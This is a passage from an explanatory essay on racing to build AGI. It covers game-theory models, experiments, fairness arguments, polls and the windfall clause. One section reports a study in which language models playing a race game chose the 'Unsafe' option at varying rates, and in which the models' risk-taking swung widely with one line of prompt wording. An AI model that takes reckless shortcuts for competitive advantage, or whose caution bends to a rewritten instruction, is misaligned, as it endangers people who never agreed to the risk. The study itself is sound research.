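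Some historians doubt that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and alliances with nuclear powers also gave countries a reason not to build their own weapons. There is even some evidence that civilian assistance makes a country more likely to seek weapons, although one of the studies behind it also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to do so.

Companies might find the bargain harder to reach than states did. The leading developers may be too close together for any of them to accept second place. A company further behind might accept it, but the leaders would still be racing each other. Companies can at least enforce contracts in court, which states usually cannot, but a contract that paid a competitor to stop competing could be illegal.

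### Publishing every discovery

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its capability research immediately. All three would then work from the same knowledge, and none could get ahead. They would slow down to the pace of the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

This is better than the 12% from removing the contest alone, because publication also removes the externality between developers. A developer that keeps its research private gets the whole benefit of finishing a month earlier but adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together. With shared research, the same extra effort brings everyone's finish forward by only a third as much, so the developer's benefit shrinks to match its share of the danger.

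Real publication would fall short of this. If developers published their findings six months late, each would keep a six-month head start on whatever it had just discovered. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms have more trouble keeping to a slower pace when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Developers could also publish their minor findings and keep the important ones secret.

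Published research would also reach foreign companies and anyone else who wanted to use it. The model has a fixed number of developers, but free access to the best methods would make it easier for new ones to enter the race. Limiting publication to domestic developers would help only if they could keep the findings from leaking. A developer that is ahead also has no obvious reason to agree to share its research, since it would be giving up its lead.

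### Paying for research and rewarding carelessness

The most obvious objection to sharing is that developers would invest less if they had to split the proceeds with their rivals. In the suicide-region example, suppose AGI is worth 200 and the players share it equally. The player that deploys it has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 − 40 − 10 = 30, and the other has an expected payoff of 40. Both are better off than if nobody deployed AGI, but each would prefer the other to pay for deployment. The cost in this example is small, while real developers commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. Investors would be unlikely to pay for that if a company that had spent much less could claim an equal share.

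This is partly what sharing is meant to achieve, because developers with less money would buy fewer chips and progress would slow. But they would also have less money for safety research. Gan's model cannot show either effect, because in it computing power grows at the same rate and safety research gets the same 5% however the developers divide the reward.

Partial sharing would deal with some of this. At the 44% share that closes the suicide region in the example, the player that goes first keeps 56%, and when AGI is worth 112.5, the difference between the two shares just repays that player's costs. But partial sharing would also need a rule about who counts as a competitor, because more companies would join the race if any company that joined could collect a share.

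Sharing the prize also rewards developers whether or not they take precautions. Suppose the two developers in the original example share the prize equally and precautions cost 6. If A skips precautions and B takes them, A expects 47.5 and B expects 41.5, even though A has put both of them in danger.

Giving the loser's share only to a developer that had taken precautions would help. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that precautions cost nothing extra, the winner keeps 70, and the loser gets 30 if it was careful and nothing if it wasn't. If only one developer skips precautions, it expects about 47 (0.95 × 0.7 × 70), less than the 50 it would get by being careful. Being careful is also its best choice if its rival skips precautions. With this condition, the winner can keep up to about 75 instead of 57, which leaves much more of the reward for investment. But somebody would have to check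 who had taken precautions, and a losing developer that had skipped them could gain 30 by lying.

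## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

Game theory predicts how developers would race if each correctly worked out its best choice. Researchers have studied how players actually behave by paying people to compete in simple games and, recently, by having AI models play one of these games.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and told each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy.

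In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points in that round. If both players choose Safe, they get 1 point each, and if both choose Unsafe, they get 2 each. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they are level.

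The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% cap has a 30% chance of a setback.

The paper's formulas give these average earnings for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

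| Cap on the risk | Both Safe | Only you Unsafe | Only your opponent Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Under the 10% cap, Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does. Under the higher caps, the race is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. But participants could switch between rounds, so a player facing someone who always chooses Safe can win the whole prize in a nine-round race by choosing Unsafe just once. Under the 60% cap, that choice carries only a 7% chance of a setback.

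The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps. Under the 90% cap, two players who always chose Unsafe would average only 7 points each instead of 59.

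The researchers added the 10% group later, after people did not behave as their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That is weak evidence that people take more risks when the danger is lower, because the difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison and not significant in the main regressions. The groups also differed in other ways, including where participants came from: 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

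### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, which are more likely to be flukes. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one version of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. In the most detailed version, the odds were multiplied by 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

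Even this result is uncertain. In the kind of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against the usual limit of 0.05). That analysis allows each pair its own general level of recklessness, which could remove chance differences between pairs but could also hide some real copying.

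The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although the paper is named after this effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when first-round choices were excluded. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. This may be because choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the leaders include many who choose it habitually.

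People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this effect, too, was only marginal in the most detailed analysis.

To explain these patterns, the researchers simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Some players always chose Safe, some always chose Unsafe, and others opened with one or the other and then copied their opponent's last choice. When success strongly affected which strategies spread, the prevailing strategy was always choosing Unsafe under the 10% cap, opening with Unsafe and then copying under the 60% cap, and opening with Safe and then copying under the 90% cap. Unsafe choices therefore almost vanished under the highest cap, which did not happen with real people. The simulation came closer to real people's behaviour only when success had little influence on which strategies spread and chance had a lot.

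Opening with Safe and then copying the opponent succeeds under the 90% cap because the loser of the race never risks a setback. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the rest of the race and loses. In a real race to AGI, losing would not protect a developer from a catastrophe caused by the winner.

### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race, each mostly against a copy of itself. They compared seven models with people over the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

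The models also reacted differently to danger. The table below shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe under each cap. The figures for people exclude the first round, and each figure for a model is based on only ten races.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
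| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. Against a copy of itself, always choosing Unsafe would earn it 61 points under the 10% cap and 7 under the 90% cap, while never choosing Unsafe would earn it 59 under either. By this measure, it played better than people did.

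Each model behaved much more uniformly than people did. The study sorted the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven. All of Opus 5's races followed two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's followed three. In a rougher sorting of whole races, about half of the people opened aggressively and then tended to respond in kind, and 39% started cautiously. The rest either took more risks to catch up or kept doing what they had been doing. GPT-5-nano started cautiously 99% of the time.

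A model can also resemble people on average without playing the way they do. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its opponent's last move did little to predict its next choice. The opponent's last move was the best available predictor of people's choices, but a program given that move and four other facts about the race still predicted them only slightly better than a coin toss.

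The biggest influence on the models was how the prompt described the executive they were playing. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one raised their use of Unsafe by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

These differences could matter if developers let AI advise on or decide when to release a model or how long to test it. A developer's caution might then depend on which model it used and on a sentence in the instructions, which an impatient manager could rewrite. If several developers used the same model, they might all make the same mistake at once. But uniformity could sometimes help, since two copies of Opus 5 both choose Safe under the 90% cap, while many pairs of people fail to.

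The results of this game do not show that some models are generally more careful than others, because a model may avoid an option just because it is named Unsafe, without weighing up the points. Pham and colleagues checked in detail whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, understood the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a round changed the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. The models in the main comparison may understand the game much better, but several of them are small and cheap, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

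The study also included races between three, four or five companies, but only with the two smallest OpenAI models. In races of three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. These races are a weak test of the theories about the number of developers, because adding companies also changed the points for each choice and made the prompts longer.

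### What tournaments do to risk-taking

Economists had already studied risk-taking in contests unrelated to AI. In some of these, taking risks only lowers a player's chance of winning, so a player who calculates correctly takes none.

In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave students 100 points per round to keep or bet in a lottery. A bet had an 80% chance of losing and a 20% chance of paying several times the stake. The student with the most points at the end of the round won a cash prize, and the others got nothing. Each student had so few rivals that the best strategy was to bet nothing and hope the rivals all lost their bets.

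Students bet an average of 18 points against one rival and 37 against three. When they also learned the previous winner's total, the average rose above 50. The higher that total, the more the others bet in the next round, copying winners who had gambled and been lucky. AI developers might make the same mistake when a rival cuts precautions and no harm follows.

*Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) is the closest test of spreading the reward among more competitors. Business students competed in groups of four over 15 rounds, dividing 1,000 units of play money each round between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project always gave them the best chance of a high rank. In some groups only the top student got the larger of two bonuses, and in others the top three did. Both schemes paid the same total in bonuses and had the same gap between the larger bonus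 and the smaller one.

In one experiment, students put about 31% of their money into the risky project when there was one winner, but only 12% when there were three. Schedlinsky and colleagues argue that people who expect to miss a scarce prize feel they are already losing, and that people gamble more to avoid a loss. If developers' leaders react in the same way, spreading the reward might reduce risk-taking in a race by more than game theory predicts. But this experiment changed how many people won, whereas most proposals for sharing the reward would reduce the gap between winning and losing.

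Some of the gambling in these games may have little to do with competition. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) had people watch a number that moved up and down but tended to fall, and decide when to stop it. In the contest, the player who stopped at the higher number won a prize. In another version there was no rival, and stopping at once was the best choice. People took similar risks in both, perhaps because they enjoyed gambling. Everyone in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much of the recklessness came from racing.

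People may take risks for rank as well as for money. Embrey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which finance professionals took more risks both when they were ranked against each other and when they competed for tournament prizes, while students responded only to the prizes. If the people who run AI companies are more like the professionals, they might still hurry to be first after agreeing to share the money.

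### How to test sharing the prize

None of these experiments tests whether sharing the winnings would slow an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han gave the whole prize to the winner in every group. A setback in their game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game left out the harm that one developer's risk-taking could do to others. Participants played for only a few pounds.

Experiments in which players endanger only themselves may understate how reckless real developers would be, because developers also put outsiders at risk. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020) studied people who made risky decisions on behalf of others. When their own pay rewarded risk, they took more risk "without much apparent concern for stakeholders". More altruistic people responded less strongly to these incentives, so some developers might hold back for the sake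 of others.

A direct test could keep the race but randomly assign pairs of players to different ways of splitting the prize. The setback would have to hit both players, and its probability would have to depend on how often either of them chose Unsafe. Suppose the risk is 60% if both always choose Unsafe and 30% if only one does. Players who make the same choice in all nine rounds would earn the following on average.

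| Winner's and loser's shares | Both Safe | Only you Unsafe | Only your opponent Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 59 | 85 | 4 | 27 |
| 75 and 25 | 59 | 68 | 21 | 27 |
| 50 and 50 | 59 | 50 | 39 | 27 |

Unsafe is the better choice in the first two rows whatever the opponent does, and Safe is the better choice in the last. If people in the 75–25 group still chose Safe more often than those in the 100–0 group, partial sharing would work better than this simple calculation suggests. The experiment should also make the player who is ahead more likely, but not certain, to win. Otherwise a single Unsafe choice could secure the larger share at little risk, and almost any gap between the shares would tempt people to choose Unsafe once.

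In another group, the winner could receive half the prize and the loser nothing, with the other half going to charity, to test whether a levy on the whole reward leaves behaviour unchanged. In half of the races, a setback could also cost a third participant £10. Comparing these races with the others would show how much players care about outsiders and whether sharing the prize protects those outsiders.

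To reliably detect a difference as big as the one between the 10% and 60% caps, the experiment would need about 140 people in each group, and probably more because partners influence each other. Recruiting some people who work at AI companies would also help, since they may care more about being first than strangers playing for £2 do.

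## Whether the reward would be fair

Suppose developer A skips precautions while developer B takes them. A wins, no catastrophe happens, and A collects the whole prize of 100. Everyone on Earth ran a 5% risk of catastrophe, but only B lost anything.

Philosophers would call this moral luck, because the outcome of A's choice depended on chance. In the 1970s Thomas Nagel described a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. If he hits someone, most people will blame him far more than if the pavement had been empty, although he drove just as badly. Anyone who thinks people should answer only for what they control has to judge A as harshly as if its AI had caused a catastrophe. Others will judge A mainly by the result, which was fine.

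### Whether the winner earned it

A can argue that it deserves the prize because it built something enormously useful, and innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while consumers got most of the rest. If A's 100 were 2.2% of what AGI is worth, other people would get more than 4,400, so the prize would be small compared with the benefit to the world, even though it was much larger than what B received.

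Nordhaus's figure is an average, and a company whose AI replaced much of the human workforce might keep far more. The figure also covers the whole value of an innovation, much of which the world might have had without that innovator. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. Bell got the patent, but there would have been telephones without him. If A built AGI six months before B would have, A's contribution was to bring AGI forward by six months.

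Skipping precautions to gain those months puts outsiders at risk. Suppose they would gain 4,400 from AGI and already have 1,000 to lose. A 5% chance of a catastrophe that takes both is an expected loss of 270. If AGI is worth 3% less to them for each year they wait, A would have to bring it forward by about two years to make up for the danger, and the leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A may deserve a large reward for building AGI, but it is hard to see how it deserves one for the extra speed it got by skipping precautions.

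### People who never agreed to the risk

A put everyone in danger without asking them. This counts against A if it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, or at least the agreement of someone who can speak for them. A 2025 public statement signed by five Nobel laureates assumes something similar. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Haggstrom lives to 65 or dies in an AI apocalypse.

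Amodei accepts part of the principle. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which leaves open whether society may refuse to have it built.

Ordinary life is full of risks that nobody agreed to. Drivers endanger pedestrians without their permission, and requiring everyone's consent would end driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a weaker rule, under which people may impose a risk on someone if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, because most people endangered by cars also travel in them or buy goods delivered by road, and the law requires drivers to have licences and insurance.

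A's gamble does much worse on this test. It endangers people who may get nothing from it, and no comparable rules restrain it. The danger is also far greater. An American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year is about 1 in 8,500. A 5% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would be more than 400 times as large.

But consent has little bearing on who should get the money. If people did not agree to the risk, paying them afterwards does not change that. If they had freely accepted it, knowing that A would keep the whole prize, they would have little reason to complain when it did. The lack of consent is a good reason to take the decision away from A, whether or not the gamble succeeds, but a much weaker reason to take away its winnings.

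### The people who die while everyone waits

A developer might answer that people would accept the risk if they understood what they stood to gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

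In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, people would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

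This doesn't mean that people should accept a risk of 97%. Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, and some of his later models account for this reluctance. The models also count only the interests of people already alive, although human extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic that he would not endorse this approach all things considered.

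The 97% threshold also comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, but a developer that skips precautions is choosing between now and slightly later. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved them all, delaying it by a year would save more lives than would be lost by waiting if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. For a 60-day waiting period, the threshold is about 0.12 points. If A's precautions would have removed a 5% chance of extinction, they would have justified a delay of more than six years.

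Bostrom favours launching immediately in many cases where the danger is low. When it is higher, the best delay in his models is typically less than ten years. He expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have built AGI, because they can then study the real system. He would therefore often pause at that point for months or a few years before deploying AGI widely, and would sometimes speed up the earlier stages. He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by shifting the work to less scrupulous developers. The deaths that delay would cause are a serious argument against waiting for decades, but not a good reason to skip a few months of final testing.

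Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because of his father's death and because he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

A launch also differs from surgery in who makes the decision. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but A decides for eight billion people, who would not all give the same answer. By Bostrom's own reasoning, people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while those who are young and comfortable have more reason to wait. Even if A was right to hurry, that would not mean it should keep the whole prize, just as a surgeon can be right to operate and still charge too much. Bostrom's paper leaves out the question of who should profit.

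### A share for everyone who carried the risk

If everyone bears the risk of AGI, perhaps everyone should share the gain. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He thought companies could still make ordinary profits under this principle.

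Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* by considering who bears the risk. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk from AI with everyone else, so they think fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

This argument assumes that anyone who bears some of a venture's risk has a claim to some of its return. Shareholders have such a claim because they risk their money. The girl is risking her life, and unlike a shareholder, she had no choice. Bostrom and colleagues do not try to prove this assumption. Their argument is for people who already give some weight to fairness.

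A cannot answer this argument by pointing out that nothing went wrong, because it could not have compensated the dead after a catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest compensating people for the risk itself, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm.

It is hard to say how much A would owe. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when deciding which safety measures are worth their cost. The figure is based on how much more employers must pay people to do slightly more dangerous jobs. At that rate, compensation for a 1% risk of death would be about $130,000 per person, or $44 trillion for the whole US population. This is about 16 times what Anthropic and OpenAI are worth together, so no developer could pay it in advance. It could pay that much only if AGI made it vastly richer, or if people accepted benefits such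 as longer lives instead of money.

Nordhaus found that consumers get most of the value of innovations, so developers could reply that their products will compensate everyone. But the people who benefit may not be the ones who most deserve compensation. The girl in Azerbaijan bears the same risk as a customer in California but may be unable to afford the cures.

Bostrom and colleagues mention a better objection to their own principle, which is that innovators might take too few worthwhile risks if they had to pay for all the risks they created but earned nothing from the benefits that spread to others. Nordhaus estimates that those benefits are very large. This is a good reason not to demand too much from A, but it doesn't justify letting A keep everything.

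Sharing the gains might not cost the winner much. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. Bostrom and colleagues add that since nobody knows who will win, most people would benefit from agreeing in advance to share the gains, much as they benefit from buying insurance.

### Fairness between developers

B has a complaint that outsiders do not have, which is that it took precautions and lost to a company that didn't.

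In the 1950s and 1960s the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed a principle of fair play, which holds that people who benefit from others' restraint in a joint undertaking should show the same restraint. In the two-developer example, A expects 66.5 if B is careful and 45 if B is not. A therefore gains 21.5 from B's care and gives nothing in return.

Robert Nozick, another philosopher, objected that people cannot create an obligation by giving someone a benefit that person never asked for. If A never agreed to take precautions, A can say that B took them for B's own reasons. B's complaint is much stronger if both developers promised to be careful and only B kept its word. If both skipped precautions, the loser has no such complaint, because it was as reckless as the winner.

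Dividing the prize fairly between developers and the public does not guarantee that the developers will treat each other fairly. The table below shows several ways of dividing A's prize, assuming that B spent 6 on precautions.

| Who gets the prize | A, which skipped precautions | B, after paying for precautions | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps everything | 100 | −6 | 0 |
| A and B split it equally | 50 | 44 | 0 |
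| B gets everything | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| The public gets half, and A and B split the rest | 25 | 19 | 50 |
| The public gets half, and B gets the rest | 0 | 44 | 50 |

If outsiders get half and the developers split the rest equally, outsiders may be satisfied with their share. But B still ends up with less than A because it paid for precautions. Giving every person on Earth an equal share would be unfair to B for the same reason. Giving B everything would more than make up for its loss, but outsiders, who had ten times as much at stake as the two developers, would get nothing.

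### Profiting from a wrong

In 1882 a New York teenager named Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of his property. The will was valid, and no statute prevented a murderer from inheriting. But in 1889 a court refused to let Palmer have the property, on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. The law of unjust enrichment is based on a similar idea, and can make people give up gains they had no right to.

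This principle applies to A only if skipping precautions is wrong, and A may not have broken any law. In Conn's article, the psychologist Joshua Greene called skipping them selfish, but it is not wrong to drop a precaution that isn't worth taking, such as a useless test. Before applying the principle, somebody would have to decide how much care A should have taken.

A might also object that it gained nothing at outsiders' expense, since they came to no harm. A Kentucky case from the 1930s suggests that this is not a complete defence. A man ran tours of a cave that extended under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and could not have used it, but the court still awarded his estate a share of the profits. A similarly used other people's safety without their permission. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can rent out the safety of eight billion people as a landowner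 can rent out a cave.

Even if A did wrong by skipping precautions, only part of its prize came from doing so. A had a 50% chance of winning with precautions and a 70% chance without them, so it would have had about 71% of its wins anyway. On average, only 29 of its 100 came from skipping precautions. Someone who objects only to profiting from a wrong should let A keep the other 71. Taking more would require a different argument, such as that everyone who bore the risk should share the gain.

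Developers often defend themselves by saying that someone else would have built AGI less safely. This is sometimes a good reason to hurry, but they cannot all be right about their rivals. Karpf accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei is the least bad of the industry's leaders, but warns that good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways".

Even if A's rivals were more dangerous, this would justify only its decision to race. If A raced to stop them from building AGI first, it achieved its goal by winning. It might need some of the money to stay ahead, but it has no obvious claim to the rest.

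### What Americans think

Polls suggest that most Americans have not tacitly agreed to the race. In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same about promoting innovation.

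The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of Americans polled opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. According to Transformer, the 64% includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. The institute organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, so its poll deserves more suspicion than one by a news agency.

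People may object to the race even if they know about its possible benefits. In a spring 2026 survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least 22% held both views.

Among people aged 65 and over, 63% expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30. This fits Bostrom's claim that older people have more to gain from an early launch, although there could be other explanations.

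Many Americans do not trust companies to make these decisions. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Almost half (49%) chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. Only 9% thought companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they did so mainly to benefit themselves.

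Verasight also asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 64% among people who were told that the proposal came from Sanders and 69% among those told only that it came from a senator, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when told that it came from Sanders, 48% of Republicans supported it.

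Support may be weaker than these figures suggest, because the question had no "unsure" option and included no arguments against the plan. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) also points out that popular policies may not be the best ones. CSAIP, which studies ways to share the gains from AI, gives people arguments for and against the policies in its own surveys.

At their November valuations, half the stock in Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $1.4 trillion, or $4,000 for each American. This is far less than $130,000, the value of a 1% risk of death by the Department of Transportation's figures. An equal share for everyone in the world would be about $170, but under Sanders's plan the girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing.

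## Promises to share the reward

Sanders's plan would take half of the developers' shares by law. A developer could instead promise part of its reward before it knows whether it will win. Such a promise requires little sacrifice at first, because the developer may never have to keep it.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known promise of this kind. A developer signs a contract to give away part of its profits in any year when they are extraordinarily large relative to world output. The paper's example schedule works like income tax bands.

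| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the developer gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a developer makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, and world output that year is $268 trillion, as one forecast predicts (both in 2010 dollars). The developer owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profits.

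No AI developer is close to paying that much. World output is around $120 trillion, so payments would begin at annual profits of about $120 billion. Anthropic makes about $7 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

An independent body, the distributor, would receive the money and spend it for the benefit of people everywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle who would run it, but they suggest letting the public elect some of its decision-makers or challenge its spending in court. The distributor would be a party to the contract, so it could sue a developer that didn't pay.

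Because the rates rise with profits, the clause would slightly narrow the gap between the winner's profits and a loser's. If a losing developer made $1 trillion in the same year, it would owe only $7 billion. The winner's advantage would fall from $4 trillion to about $3.5 trillion, so developers would still have a large incentive to race.

### When a clause would make developers safer

Giving the money to good causes could narrow the gap in another way, which Bova, Müller and Harack model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. If the winner pays for a cure for cancer, people at the losing developer benefit too. To the extent that developers care about the causes, the donated part of the reward is worth the same to them whoever wins.

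The size of this effect depends on how much the winner gives away and how much developers value those donations. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, two teams that know each other's capabilities, and think a rival's win is as bad as a disaster, face a 42% chance of disaster on average. If they value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep, the paper's formulas still give a 40% chance when the winner donates 10% of the winnings, roughly what the schedule requires in the example above. The chance falls to 30% if the winner donates half and to zero if it donates everything. If the teams place no value on donations, donating a fixed share has no effect.

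Developers in the model are surprisingly willing to accept a clause that gives away the entire reward, because they gain so much from a safer race. The table shows how much they must value a donated dollar, compared with one they keep, to prefer this clause to none.

| | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 0.5 | 58% | 33% |
| Enmity of 1 | 29% | 7% |

The clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, because developers give up a reward they would probably never have collected. Even a developer that knows it is ahead may want to sign. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader in the earlier example had a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it values donated money half as much as its own, it does best under a clause that gives away 82% of the winnings. It can then take full precautions and still win, and its expected payoff almost doubles,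 from 0.30 to 0.59.

In the model, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed. This protects those who sign from a rival that keeps all its winnings, but it also lets any one company block the arrangement. The model also assumes that the winner pays what it promised.

### Whether the winner would pay

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter version of the proposal, argue that directors of an American company could promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars without breaching their duty to act in its interests. They say courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. The stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 eventually earned him more than $5 billion, but they were reasonable pay when granted. By the same test, a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 would give up only about $650 million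 in expectation by signing. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash.

This defence gets weaker as AGI gets closer. If directors in 2026 put the chance at 10% and the date at 2035, the same reasoning would give an expected cost of well over $100 billion, more than Anthropic's annual revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign once they expected a windfall.

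Investors might also prefer a developer that had not signed. The 2020 proposal suggests that a developer could sell new investors shares that would be paid out of the profits before the distributor's share. That would help it raise money, but the more it raised this way, the less would be left for everyone else.

A developer that had signed might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary or selling its best AI to a company that hadn't signed. A well-written contract could cover subsidiaries and count the proceeds of a sale as profit. It would be much harder to deal with a developer that had become too powerful to sue and could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor shares in the developer and access to any AI that would help the developer in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post written as part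 of a study of English law, argues that even with honest courts, there is no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise.

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause comes too late. In *Predistribution over Redistribution* (2024), they point out that large payments begin only when one company's profits exceed 1% of world output. The revenue of the Bell telephone monopoly peaked at about 0.4% of world output, and the US government broke it up. A company big enough to owe a windfall might be able to ignore its promise, or governments might have broken it up long before. (Huang and Manning also say that a company earning 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of its profits, which makes the clause look much stingier than it is. It would donate 1.81% of world output, or 18% of its profits.)

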